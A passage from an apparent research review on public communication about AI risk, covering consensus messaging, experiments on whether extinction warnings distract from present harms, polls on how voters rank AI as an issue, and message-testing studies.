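The experiments reported indirect effects on support. Van der Linden and colleagues, defending earlier climate studies, point out that an indirect effect can be statistically reliable even when the message has no detectable overall effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the gateway exists for AI than that consensus messages change how many people support AI research.

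Consensus messages are hard to extend to AI's dangers because AI experts agree on much less than climate scientists do. The 97% figure for climate scientists describes agreement on a finding about the past and present, whereas the extinction warning combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities. Experts who agree on the forecast can still disagree about what deserves attention first.

Consensus messages move people towards the stated number, so an accurate figure could also lower their estimate of agreement. Suppose someone has read many headlines about doom and believes 80% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The AI Impacts survey put the figure between 37.8% and 51.4%. If that person learned this and the gateway worked as it does for climate change, they would think fewer experts were alarmed and might worry slightly less. Someone who had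 thought only a few eccentrics were alarmed would raise their estimate and might worry slightly more.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that many people may overestimate how concerned researchers are about extinction. It contrasts extinction headlines and prominent individuals' "probabilities of doom" with the everyday worries of nearly 4,000 researchers. However, it appears to draw on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which asked researchers about their main worries, not how likely they thought extinction was.

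Communicators would have even less agreement to report in a consensus message about priorities. In the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues, the most common concern was weapons and cyberattacks, which about one expert in four put among their top three worries. The next most common were the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), the loss of a shared reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Publicising the figure for weapons and cyberattacks would also show readers that about three in four experts left them out of their top three.

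Communicators could cite a larger share of experts by making a weaker claim. Most of the people Field surveyed thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and experts might agree even more widely that the dangers deserve study. Such claims are easier to defend, but they give the public no reason to put extinction above job loss or scams. The 2023 extinction statement avoided choosing between a strong claim and wide agreement by listing signers instead of giving a share, but a list doesn't show how many experts declined to sign.

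Critics can also counter a consensus message by citing experts who disagree. Van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which consensus messages persuaded fewer people once someone disputed them. False balance in the media can also distort how much agreement people see. Only a small minority of experts doubt climate change, but those who doubt the AI extinction warning include Turing Award winners such as Yann LeCun, who has repeatedly dismissed it. A journalist who quotes both sides on AI is therefore reporting a real division.

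Another option is to tell the public how likely experts think a disaster is and how much their estimates differ. A reader used to weather forecasts might take the median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey to mean that the disaster won't happen, though a regulator would not tolerate a 5% chance of a bridge collapsing. Communicators would then have to explain the number, and readers would again have to decide whether to trust them.

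## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms

A warning about extinction could do damage even if it is accurate and people believe it, because alarmed readers might care less about present harms. Researchers have tested this distraction hypothesis in large experiments, and earlier research on climate change tested the psychology behind it.

### What the critics claim

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that dwelling on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects remarks like these and restates them as a formal argument. The team is not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the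 Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but its version is more explicit than most of the originals.

In one version of the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is doing today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI systems that do not exist yet.

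Most of these effects concern companies and legislators, not the public's worries. The hypothesis therefore contains two claims that could be true separately. *Individual distraction* happens when a person who hears about extinction cares less about present harms. *Institutional distraction* happens when governments, funders or newsrooms spend less time or money on them. The philosopher David Thorstad's version links the two, arguing that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harms they cause now. That works only if some of the people applying the pressure lose interest in those harms.

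Survey experiments can test individual distraction. They can say little about the institutional kind, which would require evidence about budgets, laws and officials' time.

### The finite pool of worry

The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms needs an explanation of why worry about one danger would reduce worry about another. The usual explanation is the *finite pool of worry*, the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. A cover story by the Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the term in 1991. The story also describes a study by Hansen and colleagues of farmers in the Argentine Pampas. As the farmers came to see more risk in the climate, they saw less in the country's politics, and vice versa.

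Based on this idea, Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, advised communicators to take care when raising concern about global warming, because doing so might make people less concerned about other relevant risks. The critics of AI doom gave much the same advice 17 years later.

Early evidence from economic crises seemed to support the idea that new worries crowd out old ones, since concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States around the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic was a stronger test because it suddenly gave whole populations something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, when Britain was still in a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three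 of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not reliably change. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

On Twitter, however, the share of British location-tagged tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months after it began. People were talking about climate change much less, but they hadn't changed their minds about it. Evensen and colleagues caution that youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, which happened between their two surveys, may have raised concern and so hidden a fall.

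Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. The distinction matters for AI because a critic who says that extinction talk "takes the focus away" is making a claim about attention, while most surveys ask about something closer to worry.

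### When one threat makes another look worse

Some studies have found the opposite of crowding out. This fits *affect generalisation*, the idea that fear of one threat makes others seem more serious too. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents this idea and the finite pool of worry as rival predictions and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

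The war in Ukraine provides one test of whether a new threat crowds out concern about an existing one. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* reports a survey of 27,000 people across the European Union in January 2022, just before the full-scale invasion, and again that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries, though Europe's exceptionally hot summer between the two surveys may explain part of the rise.

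*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians living through the war, conducted in September and October 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and said how worried they were about extreme weather linked to climate change. Among those who answered 10, 56% were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. This is hard to reconcile with a small, fixed supply of worry, though it does not show that war causes climate worry, since anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

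Concern seems more likely to spread between two AI risks than between separate problems such as a war and the weather, or a virus and climate change. The company that a warning describes as losing control of its models may also make the software that screens job applicants, and a reader who learns to distrust the technology in one respect may distrust it in others. The Clearer Thinking survey of 16 issues found that people who worry about one AI issue tend to worry about the rest.

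Outside AI, the best evidence that one threat distracts from another comes from what people will support, not what they fear. LMU's *Climate policy* (2024) describes a survey experiment across Europe by Laura Seelkopf, Julian Limberg and Philipp Genschel. About 28% of people supported fuel taxes without a reminder of the climate crisis. Support rose to about 40% after a sentence about the crisis, but only to about 30% when the sentence also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. Mentioning a second crisis removed nearly all of the gain but did not push support below its starting level. However, Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which Russia's war did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

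In the equivalent experiment for AI, researchers would remind people of the risk of extinction and then ask whether they support, for example, a law against biased hiring software. Support for the law could change even if concern about bias did not.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis on AI itself. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. They ran the first study on February 1, 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on May 21 with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on June 13 with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

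Each study randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing quality and sensationalism would not vary between topics.

Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions fall under three headings:

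- *Capability*: how likely it is that AI will cause, or be capable of causing, the problem described
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within ten years
- *Impact*: how significant the effect would be if the outcome happened

The first study asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about probability and severity in the second study and asked all three in the last.

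They also *preregistered* 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data, which stops researchers from choosing a prediction after seeing which one came true. Chance can still produce false alarms, and with this many tests some are almost certain. A *P value* is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers take notice when it falls below 0.05, but in 27 tests of effects that do not exist, one or two can be expected to do so by chance. An *adjusted* P value corrects for the number of tests and is therefore higher.

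The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1–5 | +0.28 (adjusted P < 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Existential risks, capability | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1–5 | +0.18 (< 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
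| Immediate risks, capability | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate risks, impact | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nine of the ten estimates in the table are positive, although only three remain statistically reliable after the adjustment. In the first study, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, so the warnings seem to have raised concern about present harms rather than distracted from them.

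The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms such as bias or job loss 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The unadjusted P value was below 0.005, but the adjusted value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the third study, three weeks later, a larger group answered the same question, and those who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.11 points higher, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

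People rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same.

### What the null result rules out

A result that does not differ reliably from zero is not proof of zero. The published figures for the third study allow a rough calculation of what remains possible. A P value of 0.45 corresponds to an estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance between repeated studies. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 ÷ 0.755 = 0.146, and the 95% confidence interval is

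0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about −0.18 to +0.40

In the third study, the interval for the change in the perceived impact of immediate harms runs from −0.18 to +0.40 points, which excludes a drop as large as the 0.42 points found in the second study. The interval for their perceived likelihood is about −0.18 to +0.32.

A fall of 0.18 points is small, but communicators often work with effects this small. If the answers had a standard deviation of 2.5, a plausible figure for a ten-point scale, the fall would be 0.07 standard deviations. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree raised support for action by 0.09 standard deviations, and its defenders count that as a success. If an effect of that size matters when a campaign reaches millions of people, a possible distraction of nearly the same size is also worth taking seriously.

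The results exclude a strict version of the finite pool, in which concern about present harms falls by one point for every point that concern about extinction rises. In the third study, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing catastrophe by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. Under a strict pool, immediate risks would have fallen by 0.31 on the same measure, but the interval for their change runs from about −0.11 to +0.39, which excludes a fall that large.

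The third study is not enough reason to dismiss the second, though. Their estimates of impact differ by 0.53 points, a gap that chance alone would produce in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies (although a search through dozens of results will turn up a few gaps like this). An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate shows a fall of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, with an interval that ends close to zero. On this one measure, the evidence points to a small decline or none.

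The studies also differed in ways that might explain the gap. Half of the people in the second study were British, while everyone in the third was American. In the second study, each person rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while in the third everyone rated all of them. The third study's control group therefore had to consider several ways AI might cause catastrophe, even though they had read no headlines about it. If thinking about extinction makes job loss seem minor, the questionnaire may have had that effect on both groups, leaving little for the headlines to change.

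The impact question has another weakness. Participants in the Zurich experiments gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact, which is odd if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. Voters in the 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated existential scenarios as much more damaging than economic ones. Perhaps many of the Zurich participants scored every serious harm near the top of the scale, which would have left little room for a difference to show.

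### How far the experiments test the critics' claim

The experiments varied the topic of the headlines but not who gave the warning, so they tested the effect of framing, not the effect of hearing from an expert. A trusted or distrusted speaker could have changed the result in either direction.

Participants also had little exposure to the warnings, since they saw five headlines once and answered within minutes. In spring 2023 the public heard the same message for weeks, from several directions, with little else in the AI news. Events like the Harvard book talk of March 2026, where an audience heard extended arguments about existential risk, provide fuller exposure. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how people's views of that risk changed, but it did not measure whether their views of present harms changed, and it had no control group.

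Pretreatment could also hide a distraction effect. By 2024 most participants had probably already seen the extinction warning. If it had drawn their attention away from bias and surveillance the year before, the control group would have been as distracted as everyone else, and comparing the groups would reveal no effect.

More importantly, the questions about capability, likelihood and impact measured beliefs about what AI could do, not how much people worry about a harm, how often they think of it or what they think the government should address first. The questionnaire also named the immediate harms, so someone who had forgotten about biased algorithms since reading about extinction would be reminded of them and could rate them as highly as ever. The experiments are therefore a reasonable test of the finite pool of worry but a poor test of the finite pool of attention, the version that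 fared better in the pandemic research. A better test of attention would ask people which AI problems come to mind, before showing them any list.

Warnings of catastrophe can also distract from present harms without reducing concern about them. In the first study, the existential headlines raised the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 and for immediate risks by 0.18. Immediate risks still rated higher, but their lead shrank by 0.1 points. These ratings do not measure which risk people would put first. Message tests that force people to choose address that question more directly.

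A more ordinary limit is that the participants came from Prolific, where people take surveys for money, and balancing them for gender and ideology does not make them a cross-section of the public. Opinion has also moved since June 2024. Many more people now use AI, the press has reported suicides linked to chatbots, and in 2026 company heads have issued new warnings. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound for the people who took part, and no experiment of similar size supports the critics.

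The article's main text reports effects only for the existential headlines, so it leaves open whether stories about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe. Some people who work on catastrophic risk suspect that they do, and this possibility deserves the same test.

### Other experiments that vary risk and benefit

Experiments with other messages about AI also find that a warning about one harm can worsen people's view of the technology as a whole. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text on how AI could save energy, a text on how much energy it uses, or no text. Half of those who read a text saw it attributed to a scientist and half to a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

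People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Both effects are large. The negative one is about 15% of the length of the scale, whereas the existential headlines in the first Zurich study moved capability ratings by 7% of theirs. The comparison is rough, but the effects probably differ partly because few people had a settled view of AI's electricity use. They rated themselves only moderately informed about it, and reading any of the texts made them feel less informed.

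The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. It seemed to lower their expectations for their own lives and work by nearly 6 points each, but those two results did not hold up under a different statistical model. The positive text had no reliable effect on any of the three. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text was mostly about energy-saving buildings while the negative one was about AI more broadly, so the difference in effects may come from the texts rather than from a general tendency for bad news to affect people's wider expectations more than good news does.

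Effects on policy views were weaker. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of 41.7 on the same kind of scale, and lowered support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 6.3 points. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

The experiment's results are consistent with those of the Zurich studies. A warning about AI's electricity use, a present harm, made people gloomier about AI in general, which is consistent with spillover. But participants did not rate bias, jobs or extinction separately, so worry about one of them could have shrunk while the overall mood worsened.

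An older experiment found much smaller effects. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, compared a "social progress" frame with a "Pandora's box" frame in a nationally representative American survey before ChatGPT existed. The Pandora's box frame was a single sentence that mentioned both ordinary disruption and the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 59% among those who read the social progress frame and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film robots did not change opinion by themselves. One sentence is a weak treatment, and because it combined both kinds of danger, the experiment can't show which one readers noticed.

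Real campaigns also combine warnings of catastrophe with concern about present harms. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the narrative that worked best put present harms before catastrophe. Listeners did not have to choose between the two, so the distraction hypothesis may apply less to such a message than to the one-sentence warning of 2023.

### How the two sides have replied

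Arvind Narayanan, who had written the 2023 critique with Lazar and Howard, publicly responded to the Zurich paper by saying that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which the paper studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy, but thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

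The order is a fair example, since it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park a few days later supports the critics better. Three of its four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about AI's effects on society. The government replied that other international bodies were already handling present harms. One order and one summit are too little evidence to show how officials spent their time in general.

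*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against the simple claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms. But it notes that the experiments leave open the effect on institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

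Swoboda and colleagues dispute the causal link in the institutional claim. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of catastrophe. ChatGPT's success would also explain why such talk increased at the same time. More investment doesn't necessarily mean less work on present harms, because some of the money could pay for that work. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society with no product to sell. These are good reasons to doubt the critics' account of cause and effect, but they don't show that the effects are absent, and Swoboda and colleagues offer no measurements of their own.

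In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since AI governance has to deal with both. He grants that time and money are finite, but argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By his rough figures, airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thinks the standard for a danger to all of humanity should be at least as strict.

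Calling warnings of catastrophe a distraction from present harms assumes that they draw attention to the less deserving subject, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may think a slight loss of concern about deepfakes is regrettable but acceptable, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will object to any loss. A more precise experiment could measure how much concern moves from one danger to the other, but they would still disagree about whether it should.

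## Why concern about a risk does not make it a priority

A warning can make people more worried about AI and still leave AI near the bottom of their list of problems. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran in late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as important.

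These figures imply that of every 1,000 voters, 270 thought extinction likely, and about 20 of those 270 (7%) put AI in their top two issues. About 40 of the other 730 (5%) did so. *The Argument* gives whole percentages, so the true rates could differ by a few points, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been only slightly more likely than the rest to put AI in their top two. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, though, because a voter who can choose only two issues may leave out a danger that frightens them if rent and medical bills frighten them more.

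### Rating a risk, ranking it and naming it

Pollsters get different answers about AI because some ask how concerned people are and others ask which issues matter most to them. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes a survey in which more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland said how concerned they were about particular effects of AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 1,119 US adults said which issues were among the most important to their vote. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey by the research firm Public First in which more than 18,000 people in 15 countries chose their top concerns for the next five years.

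In July 2026, the polling firm Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 US adults and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup does not give people a list of problems to choose from. Its *Most Important Problem* has the answers up to September.

| What people did | When | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern about one effect of AI (Seismic Foundation) | June 2025 | 57% concerned about mass unemployment |
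| Said which issues were among the most important to their vote (AP-NORC) | October 2026 | 35% (economy: 85%) |
| Chose top concerns for the next five years (Public First) | Published June 2026 | Just over a third |
| Chose their two most important issues (*The Argument*) | May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Named the country's most important problem unprompted (Gallup) | September 2026 | 1% (economic problems: 31%) |

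The polls in the table cover different countries and dates, but their results differ too much for that to be the whole explanation. More people choose AI when the pollster names it and lets them pick several issues than when they can pick only one or two or must think of it themselves. The period a question covers also matters, because many of the dangers people associate with AI lie in the future. Public First asked about the next five years, while Gallup asked about today.

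Gallup has no category for AI. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in April, August and September 2026 and below 1% in March, May, June and July. Gallup may count some worries about AI in other categories, such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But unemployment was also at 1% in September, so the two categories would total about 2% even if everyone who named unemployment had AI in mind.

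The same gap between rating and naming appears for other issues. In April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026), 73% of US adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem and 39% said the same of climate change. In Gallup's open question that month, 3% named health care and 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change. These low figures don't show that Americans are indifferent to their medical bills, because a question about the single most important problem leaves little room for anything outside the top two or three. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 midterm elections about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for everything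 else.

In the five-country survey, more than half of the respondents were concerned about AI's effects on jobs, and 60% about AI replacing human relationships. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, report that the same people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In its press release, the foundation reported the high levels of concern but not the low ranking.

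The survey also suggests a reason why people rank AI low. Respondents expected AI to make most of the things they cared about worse, so someone who puts unemployment first may be thinking partly of AI. A question that lists AI beside unemployment makes respondents choose between the two, even though they may think one causes the other. A follow-up in Sweden, reported by a Swedish think tank with the Seismic Foundation (Futurion, 2026), found a similar pattern. Swedes saw war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the country's biggest problems and expected AI to worsen both. They were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment, while health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

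Senior congressional staff recognise that AI ranks low among voters' priorities. In April 2026, 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Jason Barabas (2016), which found that elites and institutions influence policy more than public opinion does when the public does not treat an issue as important. If so, 27% of voters could expect extinction from AI without putting much pressure on Congress.

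### How best-worst scaling works

When people rate risks one at a time, they can give every risk a high score. *Best-worst scaling*, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes them choose between risks. Trippenbach and colleagues used it on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages about AI would mobilise Americans. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

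The 1,063 participants each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random from a set of 18, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. On average, a participant saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message appeared about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

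A message would score +1 if people always chose it as best and −1 if they always chose it as worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people chose a message about jobs as best 1,100 times and as worst 750 times. It would score (1,100 − 750) / 3,540, or about +0.10. A message about extinction chosen as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times would score about −0.11. If people clicked at random, they would choose each message as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, so every score would be close to zero.

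### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score of the six themes, and those about children also scored very well. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst of the four, and existential risk ranked last.

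According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results are slightly less uniform. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality.

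A weapon of mass destruction built with AI's help is a catastrophic risk, yet it ranked above inequality and mental health, which are near-term harms. The results therefore do not divide neatly between the two categories. People may have been reluctant to choose human extinction caused by AI in particular, rather than very large dangers in general.

Each message was shown thousands of times, so chance is a minor problem. If every showing were independent, a score would vary by only about 0.02 in either direction, though the real margin is wider because each person gave several answers. The bigger weakness is that each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about a therapist AI that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was zero without it. Different messages about extinction might also have changed that theme's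 score, but they would probably have had to do much better to match the jobs theme.

### What a last place means

Best-worst scores are relative. Every answer adds one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all of them are excellent. Suppose that in one population, 40% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 30% after reading about extinction, while in another the rates are 4% and 3%. The scores could be identical in both, even though the last-place message in the first population would win far more signatures than the best message in the second. Because everyone in the test read messages, the scores also cannot show whether any message made people more willing to act.

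The test also relied on people's own judgment of what would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the choice as both which message was most compelling and which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. People may be poor judges of either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock showing that how highly people rate a political message does not necessarily indicate how much it persuades them. Someone may choose a message about jobs because they already agree with it, in which case it can do little to change their mind. A message about extinction may strike them as far-fetched and still make them slightly more worried, as the headlines in the Zurich experiments did.

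Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk, but that doesn't obviously bias them towards their conclusion that campaigners should talk about jobs and children first. They take catastrophic risk seriously, and a result favouring extinction messages would have suited many of their allies.

They offer three psychological explanations for why people gave extinction low priority, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI. The first is terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by avoiding or dismissing them. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up, which could make rapid AI progress hard to imagine. The third is the self-reference effect, the tendency to be drawn to things one can relate to one's own life, which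 Trippenbach and colleagues also used to explain the search data.

Trippenbach and colleagues' results fit some of these explanations better than others. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, so fear of death alone does not explain why messages about them did better than messages about extinction. The self-reference effect more easily explains why messages about jobs and children did well. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised concern about nuclear war although no full nuclear war had ever happened. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. A simpler explanation for why extinction messages did worse is that most people think extinction is unlikely, as voters did in the 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and prefer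 to campaign against something they expect to happen.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

A short message may be a poor test of a complicated claim. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares make a much longer case for the claim. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

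*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers to the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and said whether they agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement.

| Measure | Before | After |
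|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so a few people changing their answers was enough to move the median from one range to the next. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

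People who had heard the least about the arguments beforehand changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard a little, 60% raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. The average rose by 10 points among the 31 with moderate familiarity and by 3 among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but two people are too few to show a trend. The pattern fits Zaller's model, in which the least informed should change most when a message reaches everyone.

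The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Many attendees also did not complete both surveys, including 40 who answered only the first. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the remaining group would look more persuaded than the whole audience.

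The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice, an hour apart, just after the speaker had said what he hoped people would believe. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please but does not remove it. Soares and Kestin, the speaker and the moderator, also wrote the study, so they were measuring the results of their own event.

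Even if the whole change was real, it was modest. The 6-point rise was 6% of the scale, about the same proportion as the rise after people read five headlines in the first Zurich study. But the two studies asked different questions, and the Harvard audience started closer to the top of its scale, so the comparison does not show whether an hour of argument persuades people more than a page of headlines. The event also did not measure priority, because nobody had to rank extinction against anything else. The same was true of the YouGov poll that used the same statement.

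### Would a randomised test with experts find more?

To test properly whether expert warnings change which AI risks people put first, researchers would invite participants without naming the topic. They would randomly assign participants to a talk arguing that AI poses a catastrophic risk, a talk on its present harms, or a talk on something else, and question them again weeks later. They would also ask participants to rank AI risks and give them a chance to act.

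The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues used random assignment but did not study views on AI risks. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, on one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers told one random group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and did not name an author to the third. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

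The expert label made little difference. Support rose by 10.73 points among people who thought they were reading a policy expert and by 9.35 among those who saw no label. After adjusting for the policy and people's earlier views, the label's estimated advantage was 1.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.69 to 3.00). But every message also cited expert sources and quoted an expert, so even readers who saw no label were exposed to some expert authority. The result shows that naming an anonymous expert's profession adds little to an argument that already relies on experts.

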